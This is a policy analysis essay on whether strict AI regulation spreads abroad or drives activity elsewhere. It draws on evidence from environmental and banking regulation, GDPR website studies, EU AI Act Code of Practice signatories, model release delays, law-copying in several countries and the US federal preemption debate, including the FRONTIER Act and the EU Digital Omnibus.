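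Sandboxes for financial technology, which were running in 19 of the 27 EU member states by 2024, give some idea of what to expect. Studies that Ahern reviews find that venture investment in financial technology tends to rise when a country introduces a sandbox, so sandboxes may influence where young companies grow. But regulators could sometimes relax rules in those sandboxes, and the AI Act doesn't allow that. There is no good evidence of sandbox arbitrage in AI so far, partly because few AI sandboxes exist and the main high-risk duties don't apply yet. Such arbitrage is mostly not a concern for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

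### Evidence from factories and banks

Economists have studied relocation in other industries for much longer. Under the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with weaker ones. The evidence supports a milder version, in which strict rules move some production but other costs usually matter more.

Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used the American Clean Air Act, which imposes tougher rules on counties with dirty air, to measure how regulation affects investment abroad. Multinationals with plants affected by the tougher rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. For a company with $10 billion of assets at home and $2 billion abroad, that would mean $106 million of extra foreign assets, or about 1 per cent of its domestic assets. The most heavily regulated firms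 did not favour developing countries, though they would be expected to if they were simply looking for the weakest rules.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Imports rose most, relative to exports, in the industries whose pollution control costs had increased most. For the average industry, these costs explained about 10 per cent of the growth in trade.

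Steel from a dirty plant is identical to steel from a clean one, and for most of this period the importing country had no rule about how the producer made it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to document and test a model before selling it in Europe, wherever they trained it. That should make relocation less attractive to AI developers than it was to polluters. But moving a training run to rented chips in another country costs far less than moving a steelworks, so a rule on training or internal use that applied only within one jurisdiction could cause more relocation than environmental rules did.

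Bank lending is more mobile. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found strong evidence that banks moved money to countries with fewer regulations. The link was much stronger when the destination was a developed country with good protection for property and creditors. Weak rules evidently weren't enough by themselves. The same may be true of data centres, since companies wouldn't want to put a billion dollars' worth of chips in a country where the courts are unreliable.

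The best measurement of leakage, meaning how much of a regulated activity moves to firms the rule doesn't cover, comes from Britain. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used the fact that British regulators set different capital requirements for each bank. When requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less, but local branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' requirements, lent more. This offset about a third of the reduction, without any bank moving its headquarters.

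A similar shift could happen in AI if a strict rule slowed some developers and their customers went to others. The AI Act's wide reach limits this within Europe, while the foreign bank branches could lend in London under another country's rules. AI is closer to the banking case outside Europe, and also before a model goes on sale.

Supervision matters as well as the rules. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied 155 banks' lending to 9,613 firms in 16 countries in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*. Banks whose activities were more tightly restricted at home had lower lending standards abroad, especially where home supervision was less effective. For AI, this suggests that a strict law with a weak regulator could push risky work abroad, and that a regulator could prevent some of this by monitoring what its companies do in other countries.

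## Do companies follow the strictest rules everywhere?

Under the de facto Brussels effect, many AI companies that stay in the European market would give customers everywhere the European version of their products. The best precedent is the GDPR, because researchers could observe thousands of websites responding to it at once, and the evidence mostly counts against this prediction. American sites that strengthened users' privacy rights usually did so only for Europeans. AI developers have also varied features and launch dates by region, but the safety work they do on a model before release is much harder to vary by region.

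### What American websites did about the GDPR

When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users worldwide, which supporters of the Brussels effect theory took as evidence for it. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same. He compared weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU, which didn't have to give American users any rights under the GDPR. The other 336 were popular in Germany or Britain and served as a comparison.

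Between April and July 2018 the average American policy grew by 17 per cent and the average European one by 60 per cent. Length is a crude measure, though. A company can add a long passage that every visitor sees and still limit the rights in it to Europeans, as Pinterest did. Frankenreiter therefore also used a random sample, including 150 American sites, that human coders had read. They checked nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data deleted, and noted whether each applied to everyone or only to Europeans. The results for the American sites in October 2018 were:

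| | For European users | For American users |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of the nine requirements met | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Sites that met more than half | 52 of 150 | 10 of 150 |

Only about a fifth of the sites that met most of the requirements for Europeans did so for Americans too. Frankenreiter concludes that most American services treat the two groups differently, but his count supports this only for services that had strengthened their policies. Of the 150 sites in the whole sample, 58 favoured Europeans, and most of the rest offered neither group much protection.

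Google and Facebook were unusual partly because of their size. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to treat all users alike. By his estimates, a site with 22 million visits a month had a 24 per cent chance of doing so, and a similar site with 113 million visits had a 40 per cent chance. If companies adopted uniform policies to avoid the expense of handling two groups of users separately, small sites should have done so most often, since large companies can more easily afford that expense. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were the most likely to extend the new rights to everyone, at about 81 per cent, presumably because their customers care strongly about privacy.

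Seventy sites is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that reputation mattered more than the cost of splitting. Frankenreiter thinks the biggest companies may have hoped to convince American regulators that a new privacy law was unnecessary. He points out in a summary for ProMarket that Facebook announced its new policy during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

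A company that extends a rule to protect its reputation can easily reverse that decision. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data, but in January 2019 it limited this option to "certain jurisdictions". Facebook also departed from its uniform policy in practice. It left face recognition off for Europeans unless they chose to use it, but switched it on automatically for many Americans.

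Privacy policies reveal little about how a website works internally. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It counted the outside servers that each site contacted, such as those of advertising and analytics companies, and noted which of them set cookies, the small files that let a company recognise the same person again. The table shows how the numbers changed immediately after the GDPR took effect.

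| Website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside servers | Outside servers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Only the last row can show a de facto Brussels effect, and the drop there is small. The average site in this group contacted about 15 outside servers, so a fall of 2.2 per cent is about one fewer server for every three sites. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside servers than before the GDPR. Some of the drop may have been due to caution rather than choice, since companies outside the EU didn't know how broadly regulators would apply the law.

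Less popular sites made most of these changes, whereas Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more willing to extend legal rights. The two results may be compatible. A small site that removes an advertising tool probably removes it for everyone, because it has only one version of its pages. Promising legal rights to everyone means handling their requests for years, which may be harder for a small site.

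*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found little sign that the GDPR also reduced the tracking of Americans. If it had, the estimated effect should be largest in a comparison of Europeans on European sites with Americans on non-European sites. That comparison showed a fall of 2.9 trackers, compared with 3.9 in the main analysis.

Websites still treat visitors differently by region eight years after the GDPR took effect. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 420 globally popular sites from each of ten countries. The sites contacted 50.5 per cent fewer trackers when visited from Germany or Spain than from outside the EU. Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none in any country.

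Yu and colleagues interpret the 119 sites as a moderate Brussels effect. However, privacy laws in all ten countries generally require some kind of notice, so some of these sites may simply be obeying local law. Yu and colleagues think EU law is mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

Frankenreiter suggests that digital products may be easier to customise by country than physical ones such as cars. A frontier model is more like a car in this respect, because a second version costs so much to train.

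### Companies that cite the AI Act

For AI itself, the most striking claim comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed data on 2,973 companies in 2026. It found that 47 per cent of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But few companies cite the Act at all, according to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Only 13 per cent of the sample have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those refer to the Act:

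2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

The headline therefore concerns about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. About 34 of them are American, and roughly half of those are in information technology.

The figure doesn't measure voluntary compliance either. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But many of the American ones do a lot of business in the EU, so some are probably citing a law that binds them anyway.

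A company can also cite a law without changing its products. Only 12.4 per cent of companies worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The Foundation's own report describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article about the same data, predicts that companies may find it too complex and risky to run a separate AI governance system for each market. This is plausible for internal policies, such as who on the board is responsible for AI. It is less convincing for products, and the article itself notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by making separate versions for Europe.

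Small developers hardly mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, and found just over 1,500 mentions in more than four million project descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. The project descriptions that mentioned the Act mostly said who was responsible for complying, not how the developer had complied. Some said that the Act didn't apply because the model wasn't general-purpose. The count covers only explicit mentions in English, and many of these projects probably have few or no duties under the Act. Still, it is little evidence that the Act has changed how ordinary developers work.

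### Who signed the Code of Practice

Frontier developers matter more for safety than most of these companies, and their clearest public response to the AI Act has been to sign or refuse to sign the Code of Practice. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which is meant for models with systemic risk, calls for developers to write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

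According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, just before release a developer has to compare each risk with tiers it defined in advance and estimate how far its safeguards reduce the risk. It also has to allow a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or someone gets around the safeguards, and then weigh the result against its criteria for acceptable risk. The developer mostly sets these criteria itself, so two signatories can follow the Code while accepting different levels of risk.

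According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 developers had signed the whole Code by September 2026.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others |

xAI accepted that part of the Act and the Code promotes safety, but called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Meta declined to sign anything, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Both companies still have to obey the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, the European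 Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and it loses the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes.

Bertuzzi reports that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Code is voluntary, but these incentives make a signature weak evidence that a company would follow the same rules if Europe didn't require them.

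The big Chinese developers have less to gain from signing, since few Europeans use their chatbots. But people worldwide download their open models, so their absence matters more than their share of chatbot traffic suggests.

A rule is also unlikely to spread from Europe if companies only partly follow it there. The AI Act requires developers to publish training data summaries, which anyone in the world can read. When the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

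### Safety frameworks before and after the new rules

Safety frameworks are older than both the Code and California's SB 53. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

The new rules may still have influenced which risks developers cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its framework. Three months later the Code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, so by signing it OpenAI agreed to assess a danger closely related to the one it had dropped. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The timing is consistent with the Code's influence, although Google presented the change as a result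 of its own research. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and published a fuller one in August, three weeks after it said it would sign the safety chapter.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks Californian law. In December 2025 Anthropic responded with a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. This probably prevents the state's Attorney General from enforcing some of its voluntary promises. A company has good reason to separate the two documents whether it wants to promise more than the law requires or to be able to change its promises later.

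Some of these changes apply worldwide, because a test for manipulation covers the model that everyone uses, and anyone can read a published framework. But developers report to specific regulators, sending the full risk report to the AI Office in Brussels and summaries on internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. Japan's government has no right to see either, even though people in Japan use the same models.

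### Late launches, licences and blocked features

The best data on how often developers treat Europe differently comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU altogether. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share in the EU, about 26 per cent of its releases.

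GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but the data end before the Commission could fine developers. The attributions rely on public sources, and companies may exaggerate the effect of rules they dislike.

The only top-ranked model of its day to be delayed in the EU was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, in 2024. Europeans waited 71 days for the consumer app, but European companies could use the same model in their own software, through the API, on the same day as American companies.

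Delays to EU launches have become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The AI Act requires a developer to assess a powerful model before placing it on the EU market, and the Commission's guidelines count API access as placing it on the market, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A developer that launches everywhere on the same day therefore has to finish the European assessment before the American launch too. People in Texas then use an assessed model, although no law in Texas requires the assessment. Outsiders can't check how much the assessment adds to what the developer would have done anyway.

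The exception in 2026 was models that developers gave only to selected partners, such as Claude Mythos. GovAI thinks that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

Developers have had more trouble in Europe with images, sound and video than with text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta decided in 2024 not to release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. It also reported that Meta planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law is similar. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames how authorities apply the GDPR, not the law itself. Britain quickly decided that Meta could train AI on its users' data, while authorities in different EU countries interpreted the same rules in contradictory ways. Meta resumed training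 on British users' public posts in September 2024, but on EU users' posts only in May 2025.

Meta also wrote the exclusion into its licences. The terms for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. The Chinese company Tencent went further in December 2024, releasing its video-generation model HunyuanVideo under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. A licence can't physically stop anyone from downloading a model, so these terms probably do more to limit the developer's liability than to keep the model out of Europe.

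Companies also blame the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (Euronews, 2026). Apple cited it when it announced it would hold back its AI features in the EU, and the features reached European iPhones only in spring 2025. Neither this law nor the GDPR is mainly about the dangers of AI, so most of the known cases of splitting are weak evidence of how developers respond to AI safety rules.

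A company can respond to a single problem with one restriction that applies everywhere and another that applies only in some countries. In January 2026 people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. X then stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and applied this restriction worldwide. But it blocked users from generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear only in countries where such images were illegal.

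### Duties on the model and duties on the product

These cases mostly fit the prediction that duties on the product are easier to split by region than duties on the model.

| Duty | What it concerns | What happens outside the strict region |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy rights | Service to each user | Most American sites that improved them did so only for Europeans |
| Cookie banners | The page each visitor sees | 28% of popular sites show them in all ten countries studied |
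| Limits on sexualised images | Filters on what the model produces | X applied one everywhere and another by country |
| Limits on training with personal data | Data that goes into the model | Meta trained on other people's data and withheld some models from the EU |
| Risk assessment before release | The model | Covers everyone, if the developer launches everywhere at once |
| Protection of model weights | The model | Covers everyone who uses the same model |

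Rules on personal data don't fit the theory well. A rule on training data affects the model, so the theory predicts that a developer would either follow it everywhere or pay to train two models. Meta did neither, because the rule depended on whose data it was, and Meta could leave out Europeans' posts while still using Americans'. When that wasn't enough, it withheld the finished model. A rule on training is therefore more likely to spread if it concerns what the model can do than if it concerns the people whose data went into it.

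The evidence is also weaker for the last two rows than for the first two. Researchers have counted cookie banners from ten countries, but nobody outside the companies can observe a risk assessment in the same way. A single model presumably gets a single assessment, but it is less certain that the developer applies the resulting safeguards everywhere, since many of them are filters like Grok's.

Watermarks and other machine-readable marks on AI-generated content should provide a better test. The AI Act has required them for new systems since August 2026 and for older ones since 2 December, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain. A developer could add them only for European users, but marking everything may be safer, because an image made in Texas can easily end up in France and the Act can apply to foreign providers when people use the output in the EU. If developers still leave Americans'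 images unmarked, rules on products probably won't spread far unless other governments adopt them.

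## Do other governments copy strict AI rules?

Showing that one law copied another takes more than a resemblance. The later law must share a specific feature with the earlier one, such as an unusual category, a numerical threshold or a distinctive duty, and the drafting history must connect them, for example through a statement by the drafters or a passage of identical text. By this test, governments outside Europe have copied the AI Act's vocabulary more than its strict parts. The clearest copying of AI safety rules has happened inside the United States.

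Other governments have copied parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *The European model*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, cites Thailand's privacy law, which includes the right to take one's data to another provider and a duty to report data breaches. China's 2021 privacy law has a clause much like the EU's limits on sending data to countries with weaker protections. Some of these similarities may not come from the GDPR, however, since California required companies to disclose breaches long before the GDPR existed.

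The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf assessed the privacy laws of about 132 countries in 2017 and 2018 and found that they reflected EU provisions in many ways, as *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order* (2024) recounts. By then, the EU's first privacy directive, from 1995, was more than 20 years old. The AI Act is two years old, so the small number of governments that have copied it is weak evidence that no others will.

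### What text comparisons can show

Silva (2024), in *Decoding Global AI Governance*, a short student paper, compared 1,065 laws, bills and strategies from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. The method turns each document into a list of numbers representing its language, and then calculates

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the lists for two documents. Identical documents score 100 per cent. Singapore's documents scored 88 per cent against the EU's, China's 85, South Korea's 83, Japan's 82 and the United States' 81. Silva takes this as a sign of the EU's influence.

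The ranking gives reason to doubt the measure, because Singapore, which has no AI statute, scores higher than South Korea, which has one. The measure mostly picks up what documents are about and can miss whether they oblige anyone to do anything. For example, "Providers must assess high-risk systems before sale" and "Providers may assess high-risk systems before sale" share six of their seven words, so they score 86 per cent on a simple word count, although the first is a duty and the second is a suggestion. The same 85 per cent score would also be consistent with China copying the EU, the EU copying China, or neither.

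Long runs of identical words are better evidence of copying, because they rarely arise by chance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the runs of five, eight and ten words shared by American states' guidance for schools. One of its examples involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Two governments can therefore have matching text because both borrowed from someone else, which is also a problem when tracing AI safety laws.

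Governments agree much more on principles than on rules. Fritz and Giardini (2024) compared 11 AI rulebooks in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* and found that governments give different weight to the principles they share. A law can state the same principles as the AI Act but impose few of its requirements.

### South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Brazil

Researchers disagree about how much the EU influenced South Korea's AI law. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, sees some EU influence in how the law classifies risk and in its rules on human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, reject the idea that the law derives from the EU's AI Act, and note that it merged 19 Korean proposals. This shows that the law had many domestic authors, but they could still have read the European Commission's draft of the AI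 Act, which had been public since 2021.

Unlike the EU's, South Korea's AI act bans no uses of AI, and neither does Japan's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025). South Korea's act makes outside certification optional and provides tax breaks and research funds for national AI companies, as CEPA reports. Its term "high-impact" also matches a 2022 Canadian bill rather than the EU's "high-risk".

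South Korea's computing threshold suggests American influence. The same figure, 10²⁶ operations, appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on their own rules for general-purpose models, with a threshold ten times lower. One matching round number doesn't prove that South Korea borrowed it. If it did, the source was an order that President Trump had revoked a year before the Korean law took effect. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought it unlikely that American rules would spread.

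Vietnam's law looks more European, because it sorts systems by risk and requires a conformity assessment for the riskiest. But Vietnam already used conformity assessments for ordinary products, so its drafters could have started from their own law. EU influence is likely, but the resemblance doesn't establish it. Kazakhstan's bans match EU rules more specifically. According to Comparitech's *AI legislation*, they cover AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, scores their social behaviour or detects their emotions without consent. The AI Act bans the first two and restricts the third. Two legislatures would be unlikely to choose that combination independently.

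Japan has not copied the EU's strict rules. Its AI law has none of the AI Act's bans or fines, although Almada notes that people sometimes describe the law as influenced by the EU.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from Brazil, where the rapporteur for an earlier AI bill credited the EU. The current bill sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* (2026), the bill was still pending in May 2026, and a similar Canadian bill died in parliament. Peru has passed two laws that resemble the AI Act, though analysts cited by CEPA doubt that the country can enforce them.

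Singapore borrowed from the GDPR for its privacy law but chose voluntary frameworks for AI, so a government that copies one EU law may well not copy the next. Switzerland also decided against its own AI Act and is making smaller changes to existing laws. Norway is adopting the Act, but it is a poor example of a government copying EU rules by choice, because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on most of the EU's single-market law.

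### Are China's rules copied?

There is little sign that other governments copy strict AI rules. China's most distinctive rule, the registration of chatbots before launch, has no equivalent in South Korea, Japan, Vietnam, Singapore or India.

Some of China's other rules resemble foreign ones, but the dates don't suggest that China was the source. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires regular reminders to minors that the bot isn't human. China published its draft rules on such bots that December. The European Commission's proposal on emotional dependency came in September 2026, so either could have influenced it, or neither. China required labels on deepfakes in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but the Commission's 2021 draft already included a duty to disclose them.

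Chinese influence may be easier to find in older internet law. Commentators widely compared Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law with the one China brought into force a year earlier. But a government that wants to control what people say online could come up with such rules on its own, so it is hard to tell whether the similarity comes from copying or from similar aims.

### How California's rules spread to other states

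SB 53's main duty, to publish a safety framework, came from what the largest developers were already doing before any law required it. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Biden's order by way of the vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, Governor Newsom appointed an expert group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

The EU's influence is harder to isolate. Its Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, two months before California's legislature passed SB 53, and both rely on safety frameworks and incident reports. But the Code also drew on what companies were already doing, and a common source would explain much of the overlap, as with West Virginia and Utah.

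California's influence on New York is much clearer. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Hochul agreed changes with legislators that brought the text close to California's SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, and removed the ban on risky releases. Copying California therefore made New York's law weaker. Legislators who want matching rules can settle on the milder standard, whereas in Vogel's California effect the strictest one spreads.

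Illinois followed in July 2026. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the three states' transparency rules "substantially identical", and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws were intentionally coordinated. Illinois still went further than the other two by adding its compulsory outside audit.

When laws have matching text, a developer can reuse most of its documents but still has to comply with each law. SB 53 makes one narrow exception, which lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict. The office can't do the same for another state's rules or the EU's.

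Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk systems is the American law that most resembles the AI Act, and Almada mentions it among the laws inspired by the EU. Colorado's legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

### The federal contest over state laws

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most such laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again late in the year, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

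President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't override state law by order, so the order instead directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Hochul signed New York's act less than two weeks later. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and is about to join the Senate.

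The next attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act, offered something in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions came "almost verbatim" from SB 53. This is the strongest textual evidence of copying in AI safety law, and it fits the route from state to federal law that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most plausible in 2022.

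The draft would also have overridden the state laws it borrowed from. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt others, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill itself makes no such distinction. For three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, the closest American counterpart to the EU's.

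Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he opposed it as written. He would have accepted a clause that only replaced state frontier laws with federal ones, but he expected courts to read this one more broadly. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft replaced minimum standards set by the states with a federal maximum.

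Obernolte and Trahan responded to some of this with the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on 23 July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows how much the bargain had changed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
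| State rules it would override | Any that specifically regulate developing a model | Catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Outside checks | Licensed assessors for every large developer | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessors for very large ones |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use |

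The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the narrower preemption won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

The July bill is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would replace. Its ordinary fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated it as a single violation. The bill also counts AI spending as well as revenue, so a developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in recent AI spending would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53. An emergency order could last 90 days, the Secretary could renew it, and breaking it could bring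 fines of up to $10 million a day.

Licensed assessors would have limited power under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). A very large developer has 14 days to tell its assessor how it will respond to the recommendations, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether the planned response is enough. The assessor is required to refer the case for a possible emergency order only if the danger is catastrophic and imminent.

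The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A November revision would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep stronger ones. Developers would lose the single national standard that was their main reason to support the bill, but another state could still do what Illinois did with audits. Congress had passed neither version by early December.

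Democratic majorities are due to take over in January 2027, which should help those who want to protect state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). But views on preemption don't follow party lines closely, since Trahan is a Democrat and Utah's defeated bill came from a Republican.

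### The EU loosens its own rules

While American states were adding AI rules, the EU was postponing some of its own through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates for the postponed rules.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
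| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Some of the changes are permanent. Governments must now encourage companies to teach their staff about AI, but companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety law. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone.

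The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, the existing bans, or the AI Office's power to fine. It also gave the Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so a national regulator can't be lenient toward a chatbot whose developer is based in its country.

The Omnibus also added two bans, which have been in force since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the bans unintentionally if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. A general chatbot with poor filters could therefore fall under the bans. Legislators added them after the Grok scandal of January 2026, which came after the Commission's proposal.

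The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission's original proposal fits this explanation well, because it tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and treated the dates in the table only as the latest possible start. Legislators preferred fixed dates. But missing standards can't explain the weaker duty on staff training, which never depended on them.

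European companies asked for a pause in July 2025, and Cooley reports that member states shared their concerns. But the companies didn't get the delay they wanted for general-purpose models. Legislators also rejected the Commission's proposal to drop a register of systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. It is hard to know how much this influenced the EU, but the EU kept the rules that fall most heavily on American developers and postponed ones that European manufacturers and start-ups had complained about. One would expect the reverse if American pressure had been the main cause of the postponement.

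### A race to the bottom, or an adjustment?

Fear of falling behind clearly influenced the EU, and Draghi and the companies openly made their case on grounds of competitiveness. But there is little sign that other governments loosened their rules in response, as they would in a race to the bottom. Illinois enacted its law a week after the EU adopted the Omnibus, and the FRONTIER Act followed the same month. The Omnibus is better described as an adjustment made under competitive pressure than as part of such a race.

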